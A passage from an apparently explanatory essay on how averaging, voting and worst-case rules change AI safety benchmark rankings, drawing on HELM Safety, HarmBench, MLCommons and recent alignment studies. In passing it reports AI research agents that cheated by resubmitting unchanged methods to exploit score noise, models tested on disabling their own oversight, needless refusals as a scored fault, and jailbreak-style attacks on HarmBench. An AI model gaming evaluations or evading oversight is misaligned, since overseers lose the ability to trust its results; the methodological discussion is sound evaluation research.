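Before the split, A was at 17.3% and B at 9.3%. The split reversed the ranking, although neither model gave any new responses. Splitting the benchmark into five would produce a tie, and so would merging the two smaller benchmarks into one, which would put both models at exactly 9%.

UniSAFE's two-level rule would undo the effect of the split by averaging the eight topics into one figure for their category, which would return the totals to 17.3% and 9.3%. But someone still has to decide what counts as a category, and a tester who made each of the eight topics its own category would again get 6.6% and 8.4%.

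Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero, and that choice can matter even more. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models by their mean score on every possible subset of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests. The 70 possible subsets of four tests produced six different winners and nearly 60 different versions of the top three. Dropping half a suite is a drastic change, and SuperGLUE doesn't test safety, so I wouldn't expect the same numbers elsewhere. But a headline result that depends on which four tests somebody picked is a poor basis for naming the best model.

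The version of a benchmark also affects the average. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran nine models on a harder version of HarmBench, in which an automated attack had added text to each prompt to get past the model's training. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.898 to 0.602 and GPT-4o from 0.829 to 0.622, so GPT-4 Turbo's 6.9-point lead on the plain prompts became a 2.0-point deficit on the attacked ones. In a suite of five benchmarks, swapping one version for the other would change the gap between these two models' macro-averages by 1.8 points.

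Averages are also hard to compare when some models can't be run on every test. UniSAFE has four tasks with image outputs, and Lee and colleagues average each model over the ones it supports. Show-o supports only text-to-image generation, so its average is its unsafe rate on that task, 60.6%. UniWorld-V1 has a similar rate on that task, 59.6%, but it supports all four, and its lower rates on the other three bring its average down to 42.4%. Almost all of the 18-point gap between the two averages comes from the difference in which tasks the models support.

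Averaging can change a study's conclusions. Lee and colleagues compared four models' unsafe rates on image tasks with their scores on GenEval, a test of how well a model generates images. They report a correlation of 0.53 and read it as a sign that more capable models are less safe. The text-to-image rates alone give about 0.53, but the average unsafe rates printed beside the GenEval scores give −0.28. With only four models, neither correlation is strong evidence about whether more capable models are less safe.

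### Unlike quantities

A macro-average of unsafe rates is still a probability of an unsafe response. But an average of 0.91 on HELM Safety doesn't mean that 91% of the responses were safe, because its five scores measure different things. The BBQ score is accuracy, so a model loses points for unneeded caution as well as for stereotypes. On the other four benchmarks, two judge models grade each response and HELM takes the mean of their grades, which can fall between safe and unsafe.

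A model can lose points on XSTest by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Because both faults lower the same score, two models that score 0.95 may need opposite corrections.

It makes sense to include a test that penalizes needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would presumably get full marks on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, and only BBQ and XSTest would keep it from the top of the table. But with equal weights, a ten-point gain on HarmBench cancels a ten-point loss on XSTest, and nothing in the design of either benchmark suggests that the two are equally important. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer, gives the scores the same direction but does not make their units comparable.

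### Room to move

Equal weights also don't give benchmarks equal influence on a ranking. Across the six models, HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, a spread of 58 points. The spread is 8 points on SimpleSafetyTests, 6 on BBQ, and 4 on each of the other two. GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 14.4 points on the macro-average, and 11.6 of those points come from HarmBench. Without HarmBench, the best and worst of the six models are only 3.5 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro trails GPT-5 by almost seven points on the full suite, but by a quarter of a point when HarmBench is excluded.

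The same thing happens when researchers measure an improvement. If a new training method halved Grok-4's shortfall from a perfect score on every benchmark, its macro-average would rise by 8.1 points, 6 of them from HarmBench. SimpleSafetyTests would contribute only 0.8 points, though halving the failures on its requests might matter more than anything else the method did. The small benchmark on a grave harm gets 20% of the weight, but it can barely change the headline score if most models already do well on it.

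Dividing each benchmark's scores by their spread across models before averaging is a common way to equalize the benchmarks' influence, but it enlarges noise along with real differences. Stretching AnthropicRedTeam's range of 4 points to match HarmBench's 58 would multiply its scores and their standard errors by 14.5. Llama 4 Maverick's standard error would grow from about 0.4 points to more than 6. Each model's score would also depend on which other models were compared, so adding one very unsafe model could change the gaps between the others.

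### How much the choice matters in practice

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares the two kinds of average for 40 models trained on DNA sequences and tested on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Its micro-average is the mean over all the tasks, and its macro-average is the mean of the 13 category means. Histone modifications and promoters together contain 52 of the tasks, while two other categories have one task each.

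The choice of average made little difference to the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.988, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores moved by 0.009 on average, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The same five models ranked highest, although LucaOne and GENERator-Eukaryote-1.2B swapped places. Ledneva and colleagues also counted 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size, and the count was the same under both averages.

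Specialist models' scores changed most when the categories had equal weight. Evo-1-131K lost 0.044, Caduceus-PS-131K lost 0.028 and PlantCaduceus lost 0.024. Evo had trained only on the DNA of prokaryotes, such as bacteria, while 12 of the 13 categories concern organisms with more complex cells. Changing the weights can change a model's score only if its results differ across categories.

These results suggest that the choice of weights matters little for judging roughly which models are good. They are weaker evidence about safety suites, for two reasons besides the difference in subject. GENEB's micro-average gives every task the same weight regardless of size, so the largest category outweighs the smallest by 30 to 1, whereas weighting HELM Safety's benchmarks by their published sizes would give a ratio of 585 to 1. Two averages also tend to agree when models that do well on one category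 do well on the others, and this pattern may be weaker across safety benchmarks.

A high rank correlation also says little about any particular pair of models. With $n$ models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves. Suppose 40 models swap places in neighboring pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list. Twenty comparisons reverse, but each model moves only one place, so the squares add up to 40 and the correlation is 0.996, higher than in GENEB. Alternatively, one model could drop 11 places while 11 others each rose by one. The correlation would then be 0.988, the same as GENEB's.

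Changing the weights is therefore mainly a risk for close comparisons, which are often the ones people care about. On GENEB's macro-average, GENA-LM-Large-T2T scores 0.552, GenomeOcean-500M 0.550 and Enformer 0.549. If new weights moved one of these scores by 0.004 more than the others, the models' order could change with no visible effect on the correlation.

Rank correlation doesn't help with an absolute claim, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In HELM Safety, the macro-average and the pooled average over the prompts run put the six models in the same order, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. Yet Grok-4 falls 16.2 points short of a perfect score under the macro-average and 12.3 points short under the pooled average. A company that required a shortfall of less than 15 points would accept the model only under the pooled average.

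## The case for averaging over a panel of models and seeds

The pooled average and the macro-average both describe a single checkpoint, but most safety papers make broader claims, such as that a training method makes models more honest or that an attack gets past safety training. These claims also cover models that nobody has trained yet. A good result from one checkpoint could come from the method, a peculiarity of that model or a lucky training seed. The best way to tell these causes apart is to repeat the test on several models, with several seeds each. The panel average is then a natural estimate of what the method usually does.

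How strong an attack looks also depends on the model tested. On Kaiyom and colleagues' attacked version of HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by over 40% more than GPT-4o's, so the attack would have looked much stronger in a study of GPT-4 Turbo alone than in one of GPT-4o alone.

### Lucky runs and hand-picked models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use AI agents to search for training methods that fix ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They score each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closes.

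In a side experiment on sycophancy, the researchers removed parts of the agents' setup. The best method closed 23.3% of the gap with the full setup, 17.1% when the agents couldn't read each other's results, and 29.4% when they had no internet access but did have a literature review prepared in advance. Each figure comes from one run of the search, and repeated runs of the same condition varied by more than these differences, so the researchers call the ordering suggestive. They also tested whether it helps to start from a human researcher's idea. Performance was similar across 30 searches with such ideas and 30 without, a result that one lucky search is much less likely to explain.

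Luck matters more when researchers keep only the best result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning score is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods have measured scores that vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. Averaging five independent runs of each method would reduce the excess to about 2.4 points. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score.

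A panel also guards against results that depend on a hand-picked model. For each fault, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve among those that met their criteria. This makes sense if the aim is to repair a fault that a model really has, but it doesn't give an estimate for a typical model. It also means that faults were tested on different models, such as Gemma-2-2B for deception and Olmo-3-7B for social bias, so a difference in results between two faults could come from the models. The researchers did try each selected method on one larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement persisted.

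### When the order of averaging matters

If $J$ models have $T$ training seeds each and no results are missing, the design is balanced, and

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{j,t}\right) = \frac{1}{JT}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{j,t} .$$

Every checkpoint has weight $1/JT$ whether one averages over seeds first, models first or everything at once. The order still makes no difference if benchmarks are added as a third level, as long as every benchmark has equal weight.

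Unequal numbers of seeds break this rule. The laboratory that had trained one model five times and another once could report 10% or 6% from the same six checkpoints. A single missing result is enough to do the same, as in this invented case:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Mean for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unsafe rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Model 2, unsafe rate | 20% | missing | 20% |
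| Mean for the benchmark | 15% | 50% | |

Averaging the two model means gives 25%, averaging the two benchmark means gives 32.5%, and averaging the three available results gives 26.7%. The 50% result has a quarter of the weight in the first calculation, half in the second and a third in the last.

Results often go missing for a reason, which can bias an average over models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. In one experiment, the researchers also trained models to identify their own writing, but with randomly assigned labels, to test whether confusion about identity makes the misbehavior worse. It did for the two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. There are no figures for GPT-4.1 because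 OpenAI's safety checks rejected every model trained this way. The researchers interpret the rejections as a sign of severe misalignment. If they are right, an average over the two remaining models understates the harm, and changing the order of averaging can't correct it.

Tagade and colleagues' main experiments are unbalanced too, with one harmful dataset for GPT-4.1 and three for each of the other two models. A plain mean over the seven model-dataset combinations would give GPT-4.1 a weight of 14%, while averaging within each model first would give it 33%. They avoid this choice by reporting each model separately.

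### Relative and absolute reductions

Even with a complete and balanced grid, the order matters when the score isn't a simple mean. Relative reductions are the most common case. Suppose a training method cuts one model's unsafe rate from 40% to 20% and another's from 2% to 0.1%. The relative reductions are 50% and 95%, and their mean is 72.5%. But the mean unsafe rate falls from 21% to 10.05%, which is a reduction of 52%. A second method can do worse on one measure and better on the other:

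| | High-rate model | Low-rate model | Mean of the relative reductions | Reduction of the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | | |
| After method 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 72.5% | 52% |
| After method 2 | 10% | 1.5% | 50% | 73% |

Let $a_j$ be model $j$'s rate before training and $\rho_j$ its relative reduction. The reduction of the mean rate is then

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j \rho_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

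a weighted mean of the relative reductions in which each model's weight is its original unsafe rate. Here the high-rate model has 40/42 of the weight, or 95%.

If the two models receive equal numbers of requests, the reduction in the mean unsafe rate is the share of unsafe responses that the method prevents, and method 2 is better by this measure. The mean of the relative reductions instead measures the fraction by which the method cuts a typical model's unsafe rate, whatever that rate was before.

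However, when rates are low, a few responses can change relative reductions substantially. If each model answered 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1% is one unsafe response. Two more unsafe responses would lower method 1's mean relative reduction from 72.5% to 67.5%, but would change the reduction in the mean rate by less than half a percentage point. If a model's rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, its relative reduction is −300%, which would outweigh almost any reductions the method achieved on other models.

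Changes in percentage points don't have this problem, because subtracting and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging and then subtracting. The mean change is −10.95 points for method 1 and −15.25 for method 2. But the low-rate model barely affects the mean. Its rate fell by a factor of twenty under method 1, which contributes less than one point.

When a method is compared with the best of several competitors, it also matters whether the averaging comes before or after the best competitor is chosen. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose training separate "experts" for honesty, helpfulness and other values and merging them into one model. They test their method on four models with three training seeds each, and score it by a macro-average over five benchmarks, where higher is better. It beats the strongest competing method on each model by 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.7 points, a mean lead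 of 2.4. Averaging every method over the four models first, and then choosing the strongest competitor, gives a lead of 2.8 points. The smaller lead comes from a harder test, because it compares MAPES with the best competitor for each model, and three different methods are the best competitor on at least one model.

### A geometric mean of gains

The share of the gap closed, which Chen and colleagues use, is also a relative reduction. A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. They exclude any benchmark on which the original model already scores 0.9 or more, which keeps the denominators from becoming tiny.

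For each fault, the study combines three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $K$ shares of the gap closed and takes the $K$th root. If any share is zero or negative, the whole score is zero. In one test, agents who could see scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark found a method that closed 70.9% of the gap there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two benchmarks for that fault. The plain mean of the three is 20.3%, which looks like decent progress, while the geometric mean rule gives zero. This is an advantage when the goal is to find methods that work on every benchmark.

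The averaging rule also changes how large the difference between two methods appears. On sycophancy, the best method from an unrestricted search closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score, a geometric mean, was 26.4%, which implies about 8% on the third benchmark. The best method from a search limited to ordinary fine-tuning on public data closed 41.0% and 1.5% on the same two benchmarks, and its overall score of 6.0% implies about 3.5% on the third. The unrestricted search did 4.4 times as well by the geometric mean, but would have done about 2.4 times as well by the plain mean (36% against 15%).

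A geometric mean also makes the order of averaging matter in a balanced grid. Suppose one training seed closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, and a second seed does the reverse. Each seed has a geometric mean of 20%, so their average is 20%. Averaging over the seeds first gives 25% on each benchmark, so the geometric mean is 25%.

For two larger models, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of misbehavior together, using an auditing tool called Petri, in which one AI model tests another in conversation and a judge rates the result from 1 (safest) to 10. With ten scores, a single one stuck at its starting level would have wiped out everything else, so they changed the rule. If $m$ of the ten improve, and $c_i$ is the share of the gap closed on kind $i$, the score is

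$$\frac{m}{10}\left(\prod_{i:\,c_i>0} c_i\right)^{1/m} .$$

The best accepted version of GLM-4-32B scored 21.61% overall. The individual gains range from 9.4% on harmful uplift (help with causing serious harm) and 11.8% on misinformation to 42.5% on concealing uncertainty and 53.7% on sexual content, and the plain mean of all the individual gains is 25.5%. A reader who saw only the headline score might expect the method to have closed about a fifth of the gap on harmful uplift, but it closed less than a tenth.

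The revised formula can give a model a higher score for getting slightly worse on one kind of misbehavior than for barely improving on it. A model that closes 40% of the gap on nine kinds of misbehavior and 0.1% on the tenth scores 22%. If the tenth gets slightly worse instead, it drops out of the product and the score rises to 36%. The formula ignores the size of a decline, so the researchers separately rejected any model with a statistically significant decline. This quirk hardly affects the GLM-4-32B result, because that model's smallest gain was fairly large. With no gain on harmful uplift, it would have scored 21.4%.

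The ten scores also leave out needless refusals. Another version of GLM-4-32B scored 48.02% and did better on nine of the ten kinds of misbehavior, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model.

### Four checkpoints and a mean of −6

A panel average is easy to interpret when the method has a similar effect on every model. Here is an invented case in which it doesn't. The figures are changes in the unsafe rate, in percentage points:

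| | Training seed 1 | Training seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | −30 | −26 | −28 |
| Model D | +18 | +14 | +16 |

The panel average is −6, a modest improvement, but every checkpoint is at least 20 points away from it. The method's effect depends on the model, working very well on model C and doing serious harm to model D. Results vary little across seeds within each model, so more training runs would only make the difference between models clearer.

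The sign of the average depends on which models are in the panel. Adding another model that responds as D does changes the average to +1.3, which makes the method appear harmful. Extra seeds can also change the sign if someone averages over all the checkpoints at once. Three more runs of D at +16 would change the average from −6 to +3.4, although they add almost no information about either model. Averaging within each model first keeps the result at −6.

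The −6 gives the net change in the unsafe rate for someone who must apply the method to both models with equal traffic, but few people are in that position. A developer who uses only model D needs the +16, and a researcher who wants to know whether the method will work on a new model has learned mainly that the answer depends on the model.

A milder case appears in Kim and Lee's comparison of direct preference optimization (DPO) with MODPO, a variant designed to balance several goals. Averaged over the four models, the two methods are practically tied, at 40.63 for DPO and 40.60 for MODPO. But MODPO is ahead by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 points on three of the models and behind by 1.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two 0.4-point leads could well be seed noise, but the other two differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, and they point in opposite directions.

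An average gain can also come from a single model. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, MAPES changed the four models' scores by 0.0, +0.2, −2.2 and +8.5 points. The mean change is +1.6 points, but it would be −0.7 without Llama-3.1-8B, the model that gained 8.5.

The clearest reversal comes from Tagade and colleagues, who tested whether giving models harmless training before harmful training would protect them. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on correct medical advice and then on risky financial advice, it became more misaligned than it did from the financial advice alone. On Seed-OSS-36B, the same medical advice gave better protection than anything else they tried, so an average over the two models would not describe either one.

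The choice of cases matters in the same way when averaging over faults instead of models. Chen and colleagues report that their agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea across the seven faults for which humans had proposed ideas. The average was 8.6 hours across the four faults where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

### Steady averages with unsteady parts

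Averaging over benchmarks can make a result look more repeatable than its parts are. When Kim and Lee trained Qwen2.5-3B with MODPO using three seeds, the macro-average of eight scores was 38.96, with a standard deviation of 0.13. One of those scores, honesty, was 45.90, with a standard deviation of 2.84.

The macro-average's small variation across seeds is plausible. Honesty has a tenth of the weight, so a deviation of 2.84 points moves the macro-average by 0.28, and the other scores can move the opposite way. If all eight scores varied independently, the macro-average would have a standard deviation of about 0.38. The reported 0.13 is lower, but with three seeds the difference could easily be chance. The honesty scores are also consistent with a test of only 61 questions, on which 2.84 points is less than two questions.

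The macro-average is therefore good evidence that retraining gives about the same overall score, but weaker evidence that it gives about the same honesty score. A reader who cares about honesty needs the separate deviation, which Kim and Lee report for every benchmark, method and model.

Those deviations also combine variation from both kinds of seed. Before retraining, Qwen2.5-3B has a standard deviation of 0.50 on one version of Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares written responses. This must come from sampling or judging the answers. After retraining, the deviations on that test are between 0.37 and 0.62 for all six methods, so most of that spread may not come from retraining. On the honesty test, which checks which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, the original model's score doesn't vary, so any variation after retraining comes from the retraining itself.

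### Printing the average and its parts

Tagade and colleagues average four measures of misalignment with equal weight. One is the error rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another is the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. The other two come from scenarios in which the model could disable its own oversight or frame a colleague. They report the average alongside the separate results, with standard deviations over five training seeds.

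The average fairly summarizes how well further training repaired a misaligned GPT-4.1 model. Four kinds of training reduced the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Training the model to recognize its own writing left a TruthfulQA error of 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. TruthfulQA makes up a quarter of the average, so this error contributes about 0.06, which is most of that model's remaining misalignment.

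For prevention, the average is much less informative. All four kinds of training lowered it for GPT-4.1, but three of them made at least one measure worse. Only self-recognition training lowered every measure. Training on correct financial or medical advice made the model less likely to disrupt its oversight but more likely to give false answers on TruthfulQA, and training on general-knowledge questions had the opposite effect.

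The separate results for each measure also led to a better defense. Tagade and colleagues tested two changes to the harmful training. One mixes in the original model's statements about itself. The other, called inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, so that it is less likely to treat the bad behavior as its own default. Each lowered the average, but mostly by lowering different measures. The researchers therefore combined them, which worked better than either alone.

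## The case for ranks, votes and worst cases instead of means

The averages discussed so far all add up scores, so a large lead on one benchmark can make up for deficits on others. One objection is that scores from benchmarks that measure different things have no common unit, so only the order of the models on each benchmark should count. Another is that an attacker will look for a model's weakest point, and good results elsewhere don't make that point safer.

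### The Borda count

The best-known way to combine rankings was devised for elections by Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. When it is applied to benchmark results, each benchmark is treated as a voter and each model as a candidate. On each benchmark, the best of $N$ models gets $N-1$ points, the next gets $N-2$, and so on down to zero. Tied models share the points for the places they occupy. The model with the most points across all benchmarks wins.

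Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (*What are the best systems?*, 2022) give an invented example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. They add up each system's positions, so the lowest total wins. Adding up points instead would produce the same order.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
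| System A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| System B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| System C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

A has the best sum of scores because it leads on task 3, where the numbers are largest. C is best on three of the six tasks, and the Borda count reverses the order given by the sums.

In the running example, model B is safer on the small benchmark, model A is safer on the large one, and they tie on the medium-sized one. Each gets 1.5 points, so they tie on the Borda count. They also tie on the median, because each model's median unsafe rate across the three benchmarks is 10%.

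Colombo and colleagues found that ranking systems by Borda count and by mean score gave mostly similar results on real leaderboards of language tasks. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, and the top system was the same on all three. But the system ranked third on XTREME by mean score was sixth by Borda count. The Borda ranking also changed less than the mean ranking when they dropped tasks at random.

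### One vote per prompt or one per benchmark

When results for individual prompts are available, Colombo and colleagues offer two versions of the method. The one-level version ranks the models on every prompt and adds up the points across all benchmarks. The two-level version first combines the prompt rankings within each benchmark into one ranking, then applies the Borda count again to those benchmark rankings. The choice between them resembles the one between pooling and macro-averaging.

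If every response is either safe or unsafe, the one-level version ranks the models in the same order as the pooled average. Suppose $u$ of the $N$ models respond unsafely to a prompt. Each safe model beats those $u$ models and ties with the other safe ones, so it gets $u + (N-u-1)/2$ points. Each unsafe model gets $(u-1)/2$. The difference is always $N/2$, so every unsafe response lowers a model's score by the same amount. In the running example, A has 120 unsafe responses and B has 210, so A wins the one-level count by 1,295 points to 1,205, while the two-level count is the 1.5 to 1.5 tie.

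Colombo and colleagues used data with graded scores for qualities such as how good a summary is, so the methods could differ more. The mean, the one-level count and the two-level count each gave a different winner on eight of nine datasets. Kendall's tau between the mean and the two-level ranking ranged from 0.01 to 0.52.

The researchers recommend the two-level version, partly because of a simulation in which they reversed the order of the systems on some of 20 tasks. Under the mean, over three quarters of the pairs were in the wrong order after two to five reversals, depending on how far apart the systems were. The two-level count reached that point only after 10 or 11. However, the gaps between systems were often larger on the reversed tasks than on the others, which gave those tasks extra weight in the mean. Unsafe rates can't go above 100%, so one corrupted safety benchmark can't distort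 the mean as much.

### Other ways to count votes

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) provides eight voting rules for benchmarks, including Borda. Plurality counts only first places. Dowdall gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so the top places matter most. Threshold ranks highest the system with the fewest last places. Copeland compares systems in pairs, counts a win for the system that does better on most tasks, and scores each system by its wins minus its losses.

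The choice of rule can greatly change a system's rank. On GLUE, the human baseline was 15th by the mean but second by Plurality and Dowdall, because it had the best score on several tasks. Some rules also produce many ties. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with another system, while Borda left none.

Rofin and colleagues also asked whether any set of task weights would let a given system win or tie every pairwise comparison. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. A tester who can't justify particular weights could still report this result.

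### What ranks leave out

The main objection to ranks is that they ignore the size of a lead. In the running example, A is 30 points worse on the small benchmark and 6 points better on the large one, and the Borda count gives these differences equal weight. The result would still be a tie if A's unsafe rate on the small benchmark were 11% instead of 40%.

Ranks can also give weight to differences that are probably noise. Among Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 on HELM Safety, Maverick scores 0.99 on SimpleSafetyTests and R1 scores 0.98, a gap equivalent to one response in 100. In a Borda count, that gap gives Maverick as many extra points as its 19-point lead on HarmBench. The Borda totals are 7.5 for Maverick, 4.5 for R1 and 3 for Grok-4, the same order as the macro-average.

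Ranks ignore the size of a lead, which is reasonable when benchmarks use different units, such as accuracy and running time. There is less reason to ignore it for unsafe rates, which are all shares of responses. These rates differ mainly in how much harm each unsafe response does, and the Borda count doesn't account for that either, since it gives every benchmark an equal vote.

### A third model can reorder the first two

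Under the Borda count, the order of two models can depend on which other models are compared. Suppose we add a model C to the running example, with unsafe rates of 20% on the small benchmark, 15% on the middle one and 12% on the large one. C falls between B and A on the small benchmark, so B now leads A by two Borda points there. On the large benchmark, C is worse than both, and A's lead stays at one point. B therefore wins by 4.5 points to 3.5.

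If C's rates were instead 50%, 15% and 5%, it would fall between A and B on the large benchmark, and A would win by 4.5 to 3.5, even though A's and B's rates had not changed. The Borda count measures the distance between two models by the number of models between them, so a new model can increase that distance on one benchmark and not on another.

Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the original pair changed. On GLUE, it changed 8.0 times on average under Borda, 2.8 times under Copeland and never under the mean.

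Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose a method must accept any combination of rankings and always return a consistent overall ranking. It should also meet three conditions:

- If every benchmark ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models.

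With at least three models and two benchmarks, no method can meet all of these conditions. Borda fails the last one. Taking a majority vote on each pair of models satisfies it, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean because the mean uses the models' scores as well as their order. Adding a third model doesn't change the mean of either A or B. But the tester has to assume that a point on one benchmark is worth a fixed number of points on another.

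### When majority voting works

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in HELM's results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They treated metrics within a subject, such as accuracy and running time, as the voters, rather than separate benchmarks. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and running time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on running time and output length.

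Circles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, there was at least one case where adding a model reversed the order of two others under Borda. These counts come from searching for problems, so they don't measure how often a typical comparison would have one.

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, and real metrics often follow patterns. *Beyond Arrow* describes three patterns that guarantee a consistent result from majority voting, while also meeting Arrow's other conditions:

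- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be lined up, for example by size, so that each metric has a favorite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups, and every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- **Near-consensus.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

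The first two guarantees also require an odd number of metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. Majority voting was consistent more often than that, because the patterns guarantee a consistent ranking but aren't required for one. It gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

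Majority voting was always consistent when all three metrics measured accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. It therefore works best when the metrics largely agree, which is also when the choice of method matters least. A safety suite that tests for both harmful compliance and needless refusals may have a trade-off more like the one between accuracy and efficiency.

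Results were worse on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the three patterns, and 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other model. For the remaining 19, the researchers suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. This group excluded at least one model on 18 of the 19.

### The worst benchmark as the headline

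For someone worried about deliberate misuse, the relevant number may be the highest unsafe rate on any benchmark:

$$W = \max_k r_k .$$

In the running example, this is 40% for A and 10% for B. Although A is very safe on the large benchmark, an attacker who makes five requests of the kind in the small benchmark has a 92% chance of getting at least one unsafe response from it, compared with 41% from B, if the attempts are independent.

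The same table of results now supports three verdicts:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 4.8% | 8.4% | A |
| Macro-average | 17.3% | 9.3% | B |
| Median | 10% | 10% | Tie |
| Two-level Borda count | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | Tie |
| Worst benchmark | 40% | 10% | B |

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), an early benchmark from an industry consortium, uses a worst-case rule. It grades each system on seven kinds of hazard and takes the lowest grade as the overall one, to avoid overstating safety. Five of the 13 systems were "high risk" overall, but only three of them had that grade in every category. Pooling all the test prompts would have given hate 63% of the weight, because the builders generated many hate prompts by inserting the names of different groups into templates.

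Differences in difficulty between benchmarks also distort worst-case scores, because a benchmark that is much harder than the rest determines the score alone. All three HELM Safety models above scored lowest on HarmBench, so a worst-case headline would leave out the other four benchmarks. MLCommons dealt with this by grading most results relative to a reference model. It graded an unsafe rate of 1.4% as "high risk" for weapons, where the reference model's rate was 0.3%, but as "moderate-low risk" for sex-related crimes, where the reference model's rate was 3.0%.

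The consortium later changed its rule. *AILuminate* (2025) bases the overall grade on the unsafe rate over all responses and also grades each hazard separately.

A worst-case score also doesn't change when a model improves on any benchmark other than its weakest. Model B would still score 10% if its unsafe rate on the large benchmark fell from 8% to zero. Dehghani and colleagues object that even averaging favors well-rounded models over ones that excel at a single task. Their objection is reasonable for tests of ability, but someone defending against attackers has good reason to want a model without weak points.

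### Worst cases within a benchmark

Researchers can also take the worst case over different versions of the same request. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated deployment, with a system prompt and supporting documents. Higher scores are safer, so their worst-case score takes a model's lowest score on each item and averages those over the items.

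| | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 |

These three models have nearly the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 13 points lower than the others'. Its poor responses are spread over more items, so an attacker who rewords a request would succeed on more of them.

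Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14.8 to 36.6 points below the average. Some of that drop would occur even if rewording had no effect. A model that responds unsafely 10% of the time, independently on each of five wordings of a prompt, has an average score of 90 and a worst-case score of 59. The worst-case score is still informative because an attacker can exploit chance failures too, but it doesn't show that any particular wording is more effective.

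The lowest score is also sensitive to faulty test items. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of the altered requests preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those involving manipulation did.

### Noise in a maximum

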